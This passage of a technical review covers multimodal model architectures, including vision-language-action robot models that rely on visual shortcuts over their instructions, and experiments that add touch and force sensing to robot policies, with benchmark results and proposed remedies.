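DNA is also an easy case for this approach because it is already written as letters, so a tokenizer can record it without loss. Images and sound must be approximated with a limited set of codes, and the team has not tested One Tokenizer on either.

### Gestalt's tokens for exchange

*Gestalt* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and keeps text and images apart for the first few layers. It starts from LLaDA-8B, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Gestalt adds 16,384 image codes to LLaDA's vocabulary and fills in hidden text and image tokens the same way.

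The sequence also contains 32 learned "interplay tokens", which carry information between the modalities:

1. In the first four layers, image and text tokens pass through separate subnetworks and can't attend to each other directly.
2. The interplay tokens exchange information with both sides, so anything that crosses over has to go through them.
3. In all later layers, image, text and interplay tokens can attend to one another freely and share the same subnetworks.

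Chameleon developed an unplanned bottleneck at its end-of-image token. Gestalt has a wider bottleneck by design and removes it after four layers. Its attention also runs in both directions, unlike LLaVA's, so the question can affect how the model processes the picture.

Training began with 70 million captioned pictures, with parts of both the image and the caption hidden. For another 8 million pairs, the model received one modality and had to fill in the other. The team then sorted 13.7 million instruction examples by the information they require: 2.8 million could be answered from either modality, 4.2 million needed the text, 4.0 million needed the image and 2.7 million needed both. Training gradually shifted towards the examples that needed the image or both modalities. In one example that needed both, the text says which collar the smaller of two dogs wears and the picture shows the collar,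 so identifying the dog requires combining them.

Gestalt did well compared with other unified models that generate by filling in tokens. Its results against Bagel, which generates text in the usual order, were mixed. Bagel was ahead on six of eight tests of image understanding, including MMVP, which tests fine visual differences (69.3% to 48.7%). Gestalt led on two benchmarks that Yang and colleagues chose to test how well models combine information, by 67.1 to 60.6 on MM-IMDb and 53.2 to 51.9 on SRBench. MM-IMDb asks for film genres from posters and plot summaries, and the summary alone often reveals the genre, so the larger lead is not clear evidence of synergy.

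Yang and colleagues also plotted the models' internal vectors and found text and images more thoroughly mixed in Gestalt than in a model derived from Qwen3.8, which learned both modalities together from the start. However, they used a third party's distilled version rather than Qwen3.8 itself, and nearby vectors do not prove that a model combines their content. The main results compare Gestalt with finished models that differ from it in data, size and starting point. To show what the interplay tokens contribute, the team would need to train the same model without them.

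### Is text the obstacle?

The blog post *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* argues that changing a model's architecture doesn't address the main problem. The blogger, who works on multimodal learning, says images do little to improve reasoning in text because captions leave out most of what a picture contains.

A six-word caption drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can carry about 100 bits, while the shrunken photograph that LLaVA-1.5 receives takes up 2.7 million bits. The real loss is smaller than this difference, because neighbouring pixels are often alike and nobody would ask about much of the detail. But experiments by Schrodi and colleagues with more and less complete captions suggest that captions do limit what training can connect.

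The blogger's further claim that nobody has observed transfer between modalities is too strong. CLIP learned to recognise objects from captions, and Sun and colleagues improved models' answers to questions shown as images by training them on their own reasoning about questions given as text. Text can also supply information that is hard to read from pixels, such as a name, a cause or what is missing from a scene. A short caption can point to what matters by leaving out other detail.

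The post recommends video with sound as a better source of learning, because the two occur together in nature and a recording needs no human label. It cites Google's Veo 3, which generates video and matching sound together, and attributes some of the model's quality to joint training. Good lip movements in the output fit that explanation, but supporting it would require a comparison with a separately trained sound model.

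Natural alignment also has a drawback, since it lets omni models guess sounds from the picture. Ordinary recordings are good for teaching a model which sights and sounds belong together, but the model also needs examples in which it can't guess one from the other.

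## Do robot models connect instructions with what they see?

Robot training data have the same drawback as ordinary videos: a model can often predict one input from another. A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns from recordings of robots at work, each with a written instruction. Operators often repeat one task many times in the same scene, so the model may be able to predict the movement from the camera picture alone. A VLA can then succeed in training, and on tests that resemble it, without linking the instruction to the picture.

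Suppose the training data contain two scenes. One has a bottle on a table and always comes with the instruction "pick up the bottle". The other has a cabinet and always comes with "open the cabinet". The model should learn $p(a\mid v,\ell)$, the probability of an action $a$ given the picture $v$ and the instruction $\ell$. In these data, however,

$$p(a\mid v,\ell)=p(a\mid v)$$

A model that ignores the instruction makes no mistakes until someone puts the bottle next to the cabinet and asks for the bottle. More generally,

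$$I(a;\ell\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The left side is the information the instruction adds about the action once the picture is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the picture, which is zero in this example. If one scene allowed two equally common tasks, the uncertainty for that scene would be one bit, and a model that ignored the instruction would do the wrong task half the time.

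*APT* (2026) uses this bound to prove that when pictures nearly determine instructions, the best model without instructions has almost the same training loss as the best model with them. It then argues that training tends towards the vision-only solution because it is simpler. This second claim is less certain, because if the bottle always stands in the same spot, a model could also learn to link the word "bottle" to a fixed movement and make little use of the picture.

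### Succeeding without instructions

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA that never received an instruction. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the ordinary version. They repeated the comparison on the four parts of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with a robot arm at a table:

| Part of LIBERO | With instructions | Without instructions |
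|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

LIBERO Goal has ten tasks in the same scene, so a robot that always did the same task would score 10%.

These results show that a model can pass most of the tests without instructions, but not that a model trained with instructions ignores them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Vision Overrides Language* by deleting the instructions given to already trained models. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0, an earlier model in the same series as π0.5. So the models did respond to instructions, though to very different degrees. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models were not trained on empty instructions.

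### A new request in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues also built LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the robot a different task that is possible in each scene. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether it touched the object from the scene's original task. The gripper could touch both in one attempt.

| Model | Touched requested object | Touched original object | Completed request | Completed original task |
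|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In one group of tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the original object from the scene. The models then touched the requested object 64.4% of the time, up from 39.0%, and their success rate doubled to 40%. The researchers conclude that the models tend to reach for the original object because it is familiar, although having fewer objects on the table also makes the task easier.

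### Does the arm follow the scene or a remembered place?

An arm that goes to the original object may be ignoring the instruction, or it may be going to where the requested object used to be. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks to distinguish these explanations. In the first test, they swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction. In the second, they kept the scene and requested a different object. They chose scenes where the original task's target location, the requested object's current location and its location in training were all different.

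They recorded where the gripper first closed, so a clumsy grasp of the right object still counted as reaching it. The table gives the number of episodes:

| Model | Episodes per test | Objects swapped: old place | Objects swapped: requested object | New request: original task's place | New request: requested object's old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
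| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 |

After the swap, the first five models closed the gripper at the requested object's old location in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. In 14 of those, the object was in another object's old location, so the arm may have gone there from memory. That leaves 28 clear cases.

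In the second test, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly did what they had always done in that scene. The three π models responded to the new request, but went to where the requested object had been in training. Only π0.5 ever closed on the object itself, in 2 of 200 episodes.

This suggests another reading of some of Fang and colleagues' results. LIBERO Object puts each task's target in one of two fixed places, so the original target often stands where the requested object stood in training. In those scenes, an arm that responds to the instruction by moving to the requested object's remembered place reaches the original target, and so appears to have ignored the instruction.

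*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) also found that changed instructions often triggered other movements from the training data. Even when the arm chose the wrong object, it could still track that object in a new position. The model therefore used the picture to guide its movement, but not to choose the right target.

### Seeing the object and reaching elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models could still find the named object in the picture after it had moved. They measured attention from the words for the object to the image patches that showed it. This attention was 6.4 times the average for the picture in π0.5 but only 0.8 times the average in π0, so in π0 the name no longer directed attention to the object.

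All three π models build on the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, in which the object's name attracts attention to the right image patches. π0 and π0-FAST lost this ability during their general robot training, before any training on LIBERO, while π0.5 kept it.

To find out whether π0.5 used this ability, the team blocked two routes from the instruction to the action. In the first, image tokens read the instruction, and the tokens that produce the movement then read the image tokens. In the second, the action tokens read the instruction directly. These are the results for 200 episodes with swapped objects:

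| Blocked route | Reached moved object | Closed at old place | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the picture | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count of reaches leaves out two tasks in which the moved object was put where another object had been, so the number of completed tasks can be higher than the number of reaches. π0.5 evidently uses the picture to find the object, but the direct route often sends the arm to the object's old place. When the direct route was blocked in the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes, because both routes lead to the same place in those scenes.

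Another intervention supports this account. In a task about orange juice, the team let the action tokens attend to an instruction for a second object, while the image tokens attended to no instruction. The gripper closed at the second object's former position in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when the action tokens attended to no instruction. However, the two routes are not completely separate, because the instruction tokens already carry information from the image when the action tokens attend to them.

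### Where do instructions and visual cues take effect?

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, looked at the layers where a misleading visual cue affects the action. They trained models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then exchanged the angles. For each exchanged pair, they compared the model's action vector $h$ with its average vectors for two familiar cases, one with the same instruction ($c_{\text{task}}$) and one with the same camera angle ($c_{\text{cue}}$):

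$$m=\frac{\|h-c_{\text{task}}\|-\|h-c_{\text{cue}}\|}{\|c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\|}$$

A vector a quarter of the way from the task average to the cue average gives $m=0.25-0.75=-0.5$. A negative value means that the vector is closer to the task average, so the instruction has more influence than the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, $m$ closely tracked how often the robot attempted the wrong task.

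The team then used attention knockout to block one kind of input at a time. In all three models examined, the picture shifted the action towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted the action back away from the cue in later layers. In models that relied more on the cue, this correction was weak or worked in the wrong direction.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 moments from LIBERO recordings, changing the instructions by replacing words with synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or naming an object that wasn't there. The changes had their strongest effects mainly in the early layers of the network that produces the actions, though they also affected some later layers in π0.5. Reversing directions had a large effect, but in GR00T, naming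 an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real one.

The map of layers is more reliable for GR00T than for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi used a fast approximation and checked it against activation patching on selected layers. The two methods correlated at 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi measured errors against the original demonstration and didn't run the robot. Their study therefore shows that instructions influence the action, but not that the models understand the instructions. The recordings came from long tasks like those on which Lian and colleagues' model scored 86% without instructions, so object names may have added little information.

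### Training objectives that reward listening

Lian and colleagues' remedy rewards a model when the instruction makes the demonstrated movement more probable than the picture alone does:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid v,\ell)}{p(a\mid v)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid v,\ell)$ is the model's probability for the movement given both inputs. If the movement has probability 0.5 from the picture and 0.9 with the instruction, the ratio is 1.8 and its logarithm is positive. If the instruction changes nothing, the logarithm is zero. The system estimates the two cases by placing 64 extra tokens before the instruction in one pass and after it in another. Because attention is causal, the tokens can read the instruction only in the second pass. In practice, the system approximates the reward by measuring how well the model can predict the instruction.

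Success on SimplerEnv, a simulated test with unfamiliar scenes, rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The extra tokens alone accounted for 2.3 points of that gain. In tests where a real arm had to pick up vegetables, successful trials rose from 71 to 97 out of 120. With a block of an unfamiliar colour, they rose from 2 to 9 out of 30, compared with 7 for π0.5.

The bound at the start of this section also limits this method. If every picture fully determined the instruction, the true ratio would always be 1 and there would be nothing to reward. The method therefore probably makes better use of the small amount of ambiguity in existing data. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests a further limit, because even models designed to follow instructions better often responded poorly to instructions about how to do a task, perhaps because they had learned to use language mainly to identify the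 task.

### Correcting a finished model

Fang and colleagues strengthen the instruction's effect while the robot runs. Their method, CAG, calculates one movement with the instruction ($a_{v,\ell}$) and one without it ($a_v$), then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}}=a_v+\omega\,(a_{v,\ell}-a_v)$$

If the model predicts a 2 cm move to the left from the picture alone and a 4 cm move when it also has the instruction, then with $\omega=1.5$ the arm moves 5 cm. On LIBERO-CF, this method raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. When a separately trained vision-only model supplied $a_v$, that share was 46.3%, and the success rate rose from 13.2% to 21.7%.

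But CAG strengthens every effect of the instruction, including its tendency to send the robot to a remembered place. When Zhang and colleagues moved the alphabet soup, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 episodes without CAG and 5 of 50 with it. Their own method, PSG, strengthens the instruction's effect through the picture and removes its direct effect. On LIBERO Object with swapped objects, PSG raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

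The team had used some of the test episodes to tune PSG. On the episodes not used for tuning, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%. PSG also needs a model that can already find the object. It did not help π0.5 with a bottle of barbecue sauce, because the model did not connect the bottle's name with the right image patches, and it barely helped π0 at all.

### Making visual cues less useful

Gerigk and colleagues' method, task scrubbing, works during training. A small classifier tries to guess the task from the visual tokens, while the visual part of the model learns to make it fail. These are the results in percent, before and after scrubbing, with the camera angles as far apart as possible:

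| Model | Success with exchanged cues | Attempted the cue's task | Success with familiar cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

For π0.5, the method worked in only two of three training runs. After training, a new classifier could still find the cue in the pictures' vectors. The team thinks the visual signal kept changing during training, which made the instruction a steadier guide.

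Scrubbing also worked on a real two-armed robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. When the cup's colour and the background both pointed to the wrong side, success for a SmolVLA variant rose from 0% to 100%. However, the team trained only one model for each condition, and all the experiments had just two tasks. They also chose the scrubbing strength partly by measuring success with exchanged cues, which a developer couldn't do without knowing which cue was misleading.

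A simpler method, which penalised attention to the picture, worked less well. By the team's measure, the instruction became the dominant influence on the action vectors, but π0 still attempted the task the cue suggested 68% of the time. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports a related problem in Motus, a model that predicts video and actions together. Motus attended heavily to one stream of information, but this did not mean that the instructions in that stream determined the action.

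### Adding varied demonstrations

A more direct remedy is to record several tasks in the same scene. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each main task, plus up to two of each alternative, and tested it on a real arm. Across four alternatives with ten trials each, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. Adding CAG raised these counts to 8, 20 and 30. Two extra recordings per alternative therefore made a large difference, though they also gave the robot practice in the movement itself.

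Training a model on several tasks per scene is not enough if the objects never move. LIBERO Goal requires a model to use the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT has a 97.9% success rate on it. When Zhang and colleagues moved the objects, the model's success rate was 0%. It could have learned ten fixed movements and used the instruction to choose among them. To keep a model from ignoring the instruction or the objects' positions, the training data have to vary both the request within a scene and where the objects are for each request.

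### Is the architecture or the data at fault?

Gerigk and colleagues argue that the data don't fully explain the reliance on the cue, because models trained on the same recordings relied on it to very different degrees. Replacing only SmolVLA's vision-language backbone also changed the result. But a new backbone comes with different pretraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. The three π models also support this argument, since they share PaliGemma and the LIBERO data but differ in how well they still find a named object.

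A model's weakness also depends on the test. When Gerigk and colleagues exchanged camera angles, π0 followed the picture in 99% of trials, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests it followed the instruction to a remembered place in 197 of 200 episodes. SmolVLA, by contrast, never attempted the task the picture suggested when the camera angles were exchanged, and mostly failed in other ways, but it usually followed the scene when Zhang and colleagues changed the request. The two teams used differently trained versions of these models, and the training sets offered different shortcuts.

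The data therefore determine which shortcuts will work, while the model's design and earlier training affect which one it learns. If the recordings don't contain a distinction, a better architecture can't learn it from them, but it may preserve a connection from earlier training, as π0.5 partly did.

### From simulated tables to working robots

The 796 failures in 800 episodes show that a success rate above 90% on the original LIBERO tasks is weak evidence that a model can find a named object. They do not show how often a working robot would pick up the wrong thing, because LIBERO is an extreme case, with a few objects in fixed places, one robot arm and short standard instructions.

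Real robots have the same weakness under similar conditions. In one of Fang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 was trained on 20 demonstrations with the middle of three identical cups and one with each of the others. It then reached the correct cup only 20% of the time when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right. It did better with some objects missing from its final training, succeeding in 50% of trials with a cube and 60% with a basketball. Fang and colleagues attribute this to its broad earlier training.

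These were all tabletop experiments, mostly simple picking and placing, with ten to thirty trials per condition. Each room in a home allows many tasks, so recordings made there could be less predictable than LIBERO's. A robot at a fixed factory station may have only one usual task, and its shortcut could go unnoticed for months. An operator could check for it by swapping two objects and repeating the old instruction, then putting them back and asking for the other object.

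## What do touch and force add to vision?

A robot that finds the right object can still fail once it makes contact. A plug can catch on the rim of a socket, and a potato chip can break in the gripper. Most VLAs rely on cameras and proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions, but several teams have added touch or force sensors. Their experiments also test integration, because a model can receive touch data without using it.

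### What the sensors measure

Proprioception shows where the arm is and how far the gripper is open, but not what the gripper is pressing against. If the fingers stop 20 mm apart, an object may be between them, or the model may have set that gap as the target.

Touch sensors usually sit on the inner surfaces of a robot's fingers. One type, the pressure array, is a grid of small cells that each measure how hard something presses on them. *TacVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an array of 120 cells in a 15 × 8 grid. It shows the location and strength of a contact, but it measures only force at right angles to its surface, so it can't directly detect the sideways pull of an object that is about to slip.

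A camera-based touch sensor, such as GelSight, films a soft pad from behind while an object deforms it. The images show shape and texture, and also how the pad stretches. Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *VTAM*, turn this stretching into a rough stand-in for force. They compare each image with one taken without contact, work out how far each point $p$ has moved, $u(p)$, and average over the image:

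$$f_x=\text{mean}\,u_x(p),\qquad f_y=\text{mean}\,u_y(p),\qquad f_z=\text{mean}\,\nabla\!\cdot u(p)$$

The first two values measure how far the pad has shifted sideways, and the third measures how much its surface pattern has spread out or contracted, all in pixels rather than newtons. If every point moves two pixels to the right, $f_x$ is 2 and the others are 0. If the points move evenly away from the centre, the sideways shifts cancel and only $f_z$ is above zero.

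A force/torque sensor in the wrist measures the total push and twist on the gripper, as three forces and three torques. It can detect when a plug hits a socket, but it can't measure how hard the fingers grip. If the fingers squeeze a chip with 5 newtons from each side, the two forces cancel out at the wrist, as they would at 50 newtons.

### What a camera misses

When a gripper pushes a plug into a socket, the plug hides the holes from the wrist camera. Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) recorded the force during this task in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*. The force is zero on the approach, rises when the plug touches the socket, drops as the prongs enter and rises sharply when the plug is fully in. If the plug is stuck on the rim, the force builds up without dropping, and if the robot stops too early, the last rise is missing. These differences are clear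 even when the picture hardly changes. In another task, the team used keys that looked identical but had different lengths, so the robot had to feel when the key reached the end of the lock.

A camera can also miss a loss of contact. In Tian, Zheng and colleagues' *VT-WAM* (2026), researchers lowered the surface under a vase while a robot was wiping it. The wiper no longer touched the vase, but the wrist camera's view barely changed. A model trained to attend to touch during contact regained contact with the vase. A version without that training kept most of its attention on the camera image and did not respond.

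### Slow plans and fast contact

Contact changes faster than large robot models can plan. The model in Ma, Wei and colleagues' *TacPAC* (2026) takes 629 milliseconds to plan 48 commands, which the arm carries out at 30 per second. The arm finishes all 48 before the model plans again, so by the last command, the observations behind the plan are about 2.2 seconds old.

The sensors also run at different speeds. In Parés-Morlans and colleagues' robot, the cameras take 15 pictures per second, the force sensor takes 400 readings per second and the controller adjusts the joints 1,000 times per second. The force sensor takes about 27 readings for every picture.

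Most touch readings add little new information. Ma and colleagues analysed 296 recordings and found that the moments around the start or end of contact made up 4.9% of the frames but accounted for 18.6% of the change in the touch images. A model that learns from all frames equally has few examples of the moments that matter most.

Fast feedback is not always necessary, however. VTAM received new touch readings only once per second and still succeeded in 75% to 95% of trials on real tasks, including moving potato chips and peeling a cucumber.

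### Touch as one more input

The simplest way to add touch is to turn each reading into tokens and place them beside those for images and text. Four teams compared a model of this kind with the vision-only VLA π0.5. Tian and colleagues tested surface tasks (wiping and peeling) and insertions. The TacVLA team had a robot take apart locked pieces and pick objects out of a box that the front camera couldn't see into. Tao, Li and Wang (2026), in *ForeTac-VLA*, used four tasks, such as unscrewing a cap, and Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling the Unexpected*, used five, such as screwing in a light bulb. The table gives average success in percent:

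| Tasks | Trials per model | Vision only | Touch as plain input |
|---|---|---|---|
| VT-WAM, surfaces | 60 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| VT-WAM, insertions | 60 | 28.3 | 38.3 |
| TacVLA, taking apart | 80 | 63.8 | 71.3 |
| TacVLA, picking from a box | 20 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| ForeTac-VLA, four tasks | 80 | 58.8 | 68.8 |
| *Feeling the Unexpected*, five tasks | 95 | 22.9 | 19.5 |

Plain touch input helped in four of the six comparisons. Tian and colleagues suggest that using touch only as an input isn't enough, but their evidence comes from the surface tasks, where the difference was two successes in 60 trials. Their touch model, OmniVTLA, also differs from π0.5 in ways other than touch.

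The loss in the last row may come from the system's use of a general-purpose image encoder for touch. When the same team used an encoder already trained on touch images, average success rose to 39.5%.

Several of the teams attribute their disappointing results to training that favours vision, because the camera image is informative nearly all the time while touch provides no information until contact. Omni models may underuse sound for a similar reason.

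### Gates that open on contact or surprise

TacVLA uses touch data only during contact. A gate opens when enough sensor cells exceed a pressure threshold. Otherwise, the system sets the touch tokens to zero and hides them from attention, so noise from an idle sensor can't disturb the robot's approach. With the gate, the success rate rose from 71.3% to 83.8% on taking pieces apart and from 40% to 70% on picking from a box. Because the gate is either fully open or closed, a very light touch may not open it.

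ResTacVLA, the system in *Feeling the Unexpected*, has a more gradual gate. A small network looks at the wrist camera's image and predicts what the touch sensor should register. It gives a best guess $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. The system subtracts the guess from the actual touch vector $z$ and replaces the difference, $r=z-\mu$, with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. This entry becomes a touch token $p$, which the gate mixes with a fixed "no contact" token $e_0$:

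$$e=g\,p+(1-g)\,e_0$$

The gate value $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $\sigma$, so touch gets more weight when vision predicts it poorly. This is somewhat like the way people give more weight to the more reliable sense.

The paper describes this as a response to surprise, but the network computes $\sigma$ from the image alone. The gate can therefore open when a surprise is likely, but not in response to one that has happened. If the image looks familiar and the prediction is confidently wrong, $g$ stays small however large $r$ is.

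ResTacVLA completed the five tasks 58.4% of the time on average, compared with 22.9% for vision alone. The paper's own averages, 62.8% and 28.2%, also count lining up the object as a separate success in three tasks. On two of the tasks, leaving the gate fully open lowered average success from 60.0% to 46.7%. Removing the codebook lowered it further, to 33.3%, so how the system represented touch seems to have mattered more than the gate.

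### How TacPAC predicts touch and corrects its plan

TacPAC belongs to a class of systems called world-action models, which predict future observations along with the robot's movements. It uses two camera-based touch sensors and works as follows:

1. One part of the network predicts the coming camera and touch images together, treating the touch sensors as extra cameras. A second part plans the 48 commands and attends to these predictions, so the plan takes into account the contact that the model expects.
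2. The arm starts to move. Meanwhile, the system runs the finished prediction and plan through the network once more and stores the attention keys and values for the touch and action tokens. This takes 63 milliseconds.
3. When a new touch image arrives, a third part of the network, the tactile expert, receives it along with the commands already carried out and those still to come. It also attends to the stored prediction, so it can relate the contact it senses to the contact that the plan assumed.
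4. The tactile expert outputs a correction for each remaining command. This takes 30 milliseconds, about a twentieth of the time needed for a new plan.
5. The system adds the correction to the original plan. The next correction replaces this one instead of adding to it, so one bad correction doesn't carry over.

The tactile expert learns from human demonstrations while the rest of the network stays fixed. If $\hat a_i$ is the planned command, $\Delta a_i$ the correction and $a_i$ what the demonstrator did, training minimises the average of

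$$\|\hat a_i+\Delta a_i-a_i\|^2$$

over the commands still to come. If the plan would push a plug 2.0 mm and the demonstrator pushed it 1.5 mm, the ideal correction is −0.5 mm. The touch images in training come from the demonstrator's movements, not from the robot's own mistakes, so the expert has to generalise to contacts that a faulty plan produces.

Ma and colleagues tested five versions with 20 trials on each of five tasks: inserting a charger plug, moving fruit, moving a potato chip, standing up an empty bottle and inserting a computer card. These are the success rates in percent:

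| Version | Plug | Fruit | Chip | Bottle | Card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 15 | 30 | 60 | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Corrects from touch, no prediction | 40 | 25 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 33 |
| Predicts touch, no correction | 35 | 50 | 65 | 20 | 15 | 37 |
| Both, but the expert can't access the predicted touch | 40 | 50 | 75 | 40 | 30 | 47 |
| Full TacPAC | 80 | 65 | 90 | 40 | 45 | 64 |

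The last two rows are the best evidence that comparing expected with actual touch helps, because those versions differ only in whether the expert has access to the prediction. If access made no difference, a gap of 17 points or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But almost half of the gain came from the plug, and there was no gain for the bottle.

The vision-only version of TacPAC is a fair baseline for judging its components, but not for judging vision in general. π0.5 averaged 36% on the same tasks without touch. T-Rex, the strongest rival, averaged 48%; it uses touch to correct its movements but doesn't predict touch.

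### What does prediction contribute?

VT-WAM also predicts touch and movement together. To save time, it skips predicting future camera images while controlling the robot. Across six tasks with 20 trials each, it scored 71.7%, compared with 45.0% for the strongest baseline, the vision-only Fast-WAM. Trials on the surface tasks could earn half a point for covering more than half of the target area.

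Tian and colleagues examined two of these tasks more closely, wiping a vase and inserting a tube. Fast-WAM scored 55% and 25%. When the planned movements could draw only on the current touch reading, the scores were 40% and 30%. When they could draw on the whole predicted sequence, the scores rose to 70% and 50%. A further change brought them to 85% and 55%. It penalised the model during contact whenever the share of attention going to vision, $p_v$, exceeded the share going to touch, $p_t$:

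$$\text{penalty}=\max(0,\;p_v-p_t)$$

ForeTac-VLA predicts pressure readings 83 to 333 milliseconds ahead. It succeeded in 95% of 80 trials, compared with 80% for a version without forecasts. A simpler version with forecasts, which used only one-way attention between touch and the other inputs, succeeded in 81.3%. The benefit of forecasting therefore depended on how the model combined its inputs.

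Prediction may also help by teaching a model what touch readings mean. VTAM learns to predict future camera and touch images during training but doesn't generate them while it controls the robot. When Yuan and colleagues left out this training and fed the touch features straight to the part that plans movements, the robot failed on every task they tested. TacPAC's gain is separate because it comes from comparing prediction with sensation while the robot is moving.

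### Missing force or imprecise movement?

Some failures at contact have causes other than a missing sense. Parés-Morlans and colleagues distinguish precision failures, in which the robot can't make a small enough adjustment, from force failures, in which it doesn't respond to the forces on it. Their system, FACT, has a separate remedy for each.

To improve precision, they changed only the training. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. It trains on movements with varying amounts of noise, but the usual schedule includes few that are almost clean, from which it would learn the final small adjustments. The new schedule includes about six times as many.

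For force, the current reading adjusts how strongly each layer responds, and the model also receives the readings from the previous two seconds. Each model had 40 trials per task, and all the team's experiments together came to almost 2,500 trials on a real robot. ForceVLA and TA-VLA are earlier designs that add force to a VLA. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model | Plug | USB | Button | Erasing | Key | Average |
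|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, vision only | 30.0 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 100.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 |
| π0.5 with new schedule | 50.0 | 47.5 | 57.5 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 56.0 |
| FACT (schedule and force) | 57.5 | 47.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 66.0 |
| ForceVLA | 32.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 77.5 | 42.5 | 40.5 |
| TA-VLA | 30.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 97.5 | 15.0 | 37.5 |

The training schedule accounted for 17 points of FACT's 27-point gain over π0.5, without any force input. Force input helped most on the key and button tasks, where the robot has to detect a sudden change in resistance, and added nothing on the USB connector task.

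Vision alone was enough to erase the board because the robot's controller gives way slightly on contact and keeps the eraser pressed against the surface. A simple mechanism outside the model can therefore do some of what other teams use touch for.

The researchers also retrained each force model with random numbers in place of the force readings. FACT fell from 60% to 5% on the key and from 75% to 17.5% on the button, so it was clearly using the real readings. TA-VLA showed no significant change on any of the three tasks. The drops overstate how much force contributes to FACT, because the random numbers themselves hurt performance. With the new schedule and no force input, π0.5 scored 37.5% on the key and 57.5% on the button.

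### Can touch replace a wrist camera?

Many robots carry a camera on the wrist for a close view of the gripper. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, tested whether pressure arrays on the fingers could take its place. The robot always kept two other cameras. The team trained a policy called ACT, much smaller than a VLA, with and without touch, and on three tasks also with and without the wrist camera. Each figure is a success rate in percent over 60 trials:

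| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7 | 50.0 | 81.7 | 71.7 |
| Insert a plug | 15.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 21.7 | 46.7 | 71.7 | 65.0 |

Touch alone did better than the wrist camera alone on all three tasks, and significantly better on the bag and whiteboard tasks. Touch added less when the wrist camera was present, which suggests that the two supply some of the same information.

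Adding the camera to a robot that already had touch lowered its success by 10 points on the bag task and about 7 on the whiteboard task. Neither drop is statistically significant, and the team trained each version only once, so both could be due to chance. On the whiteboard task, the robot with both sensors picked up the eraser less often (42 times in 60, compared with 48 without the camera) but wiped about as reliably once it was holding the eraser. Some omni models also did worse with an extra input.

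Touch helped less when the cameras could see what mattered. The robot succeeded at placing a rigid block 60% of the time with or without touch. The results also weaken the case against plain touch input, because ACT received the pressure maps as two extra images, with no gate and no prediction. Yang and colleagues tested only one robot and one type of sensor.

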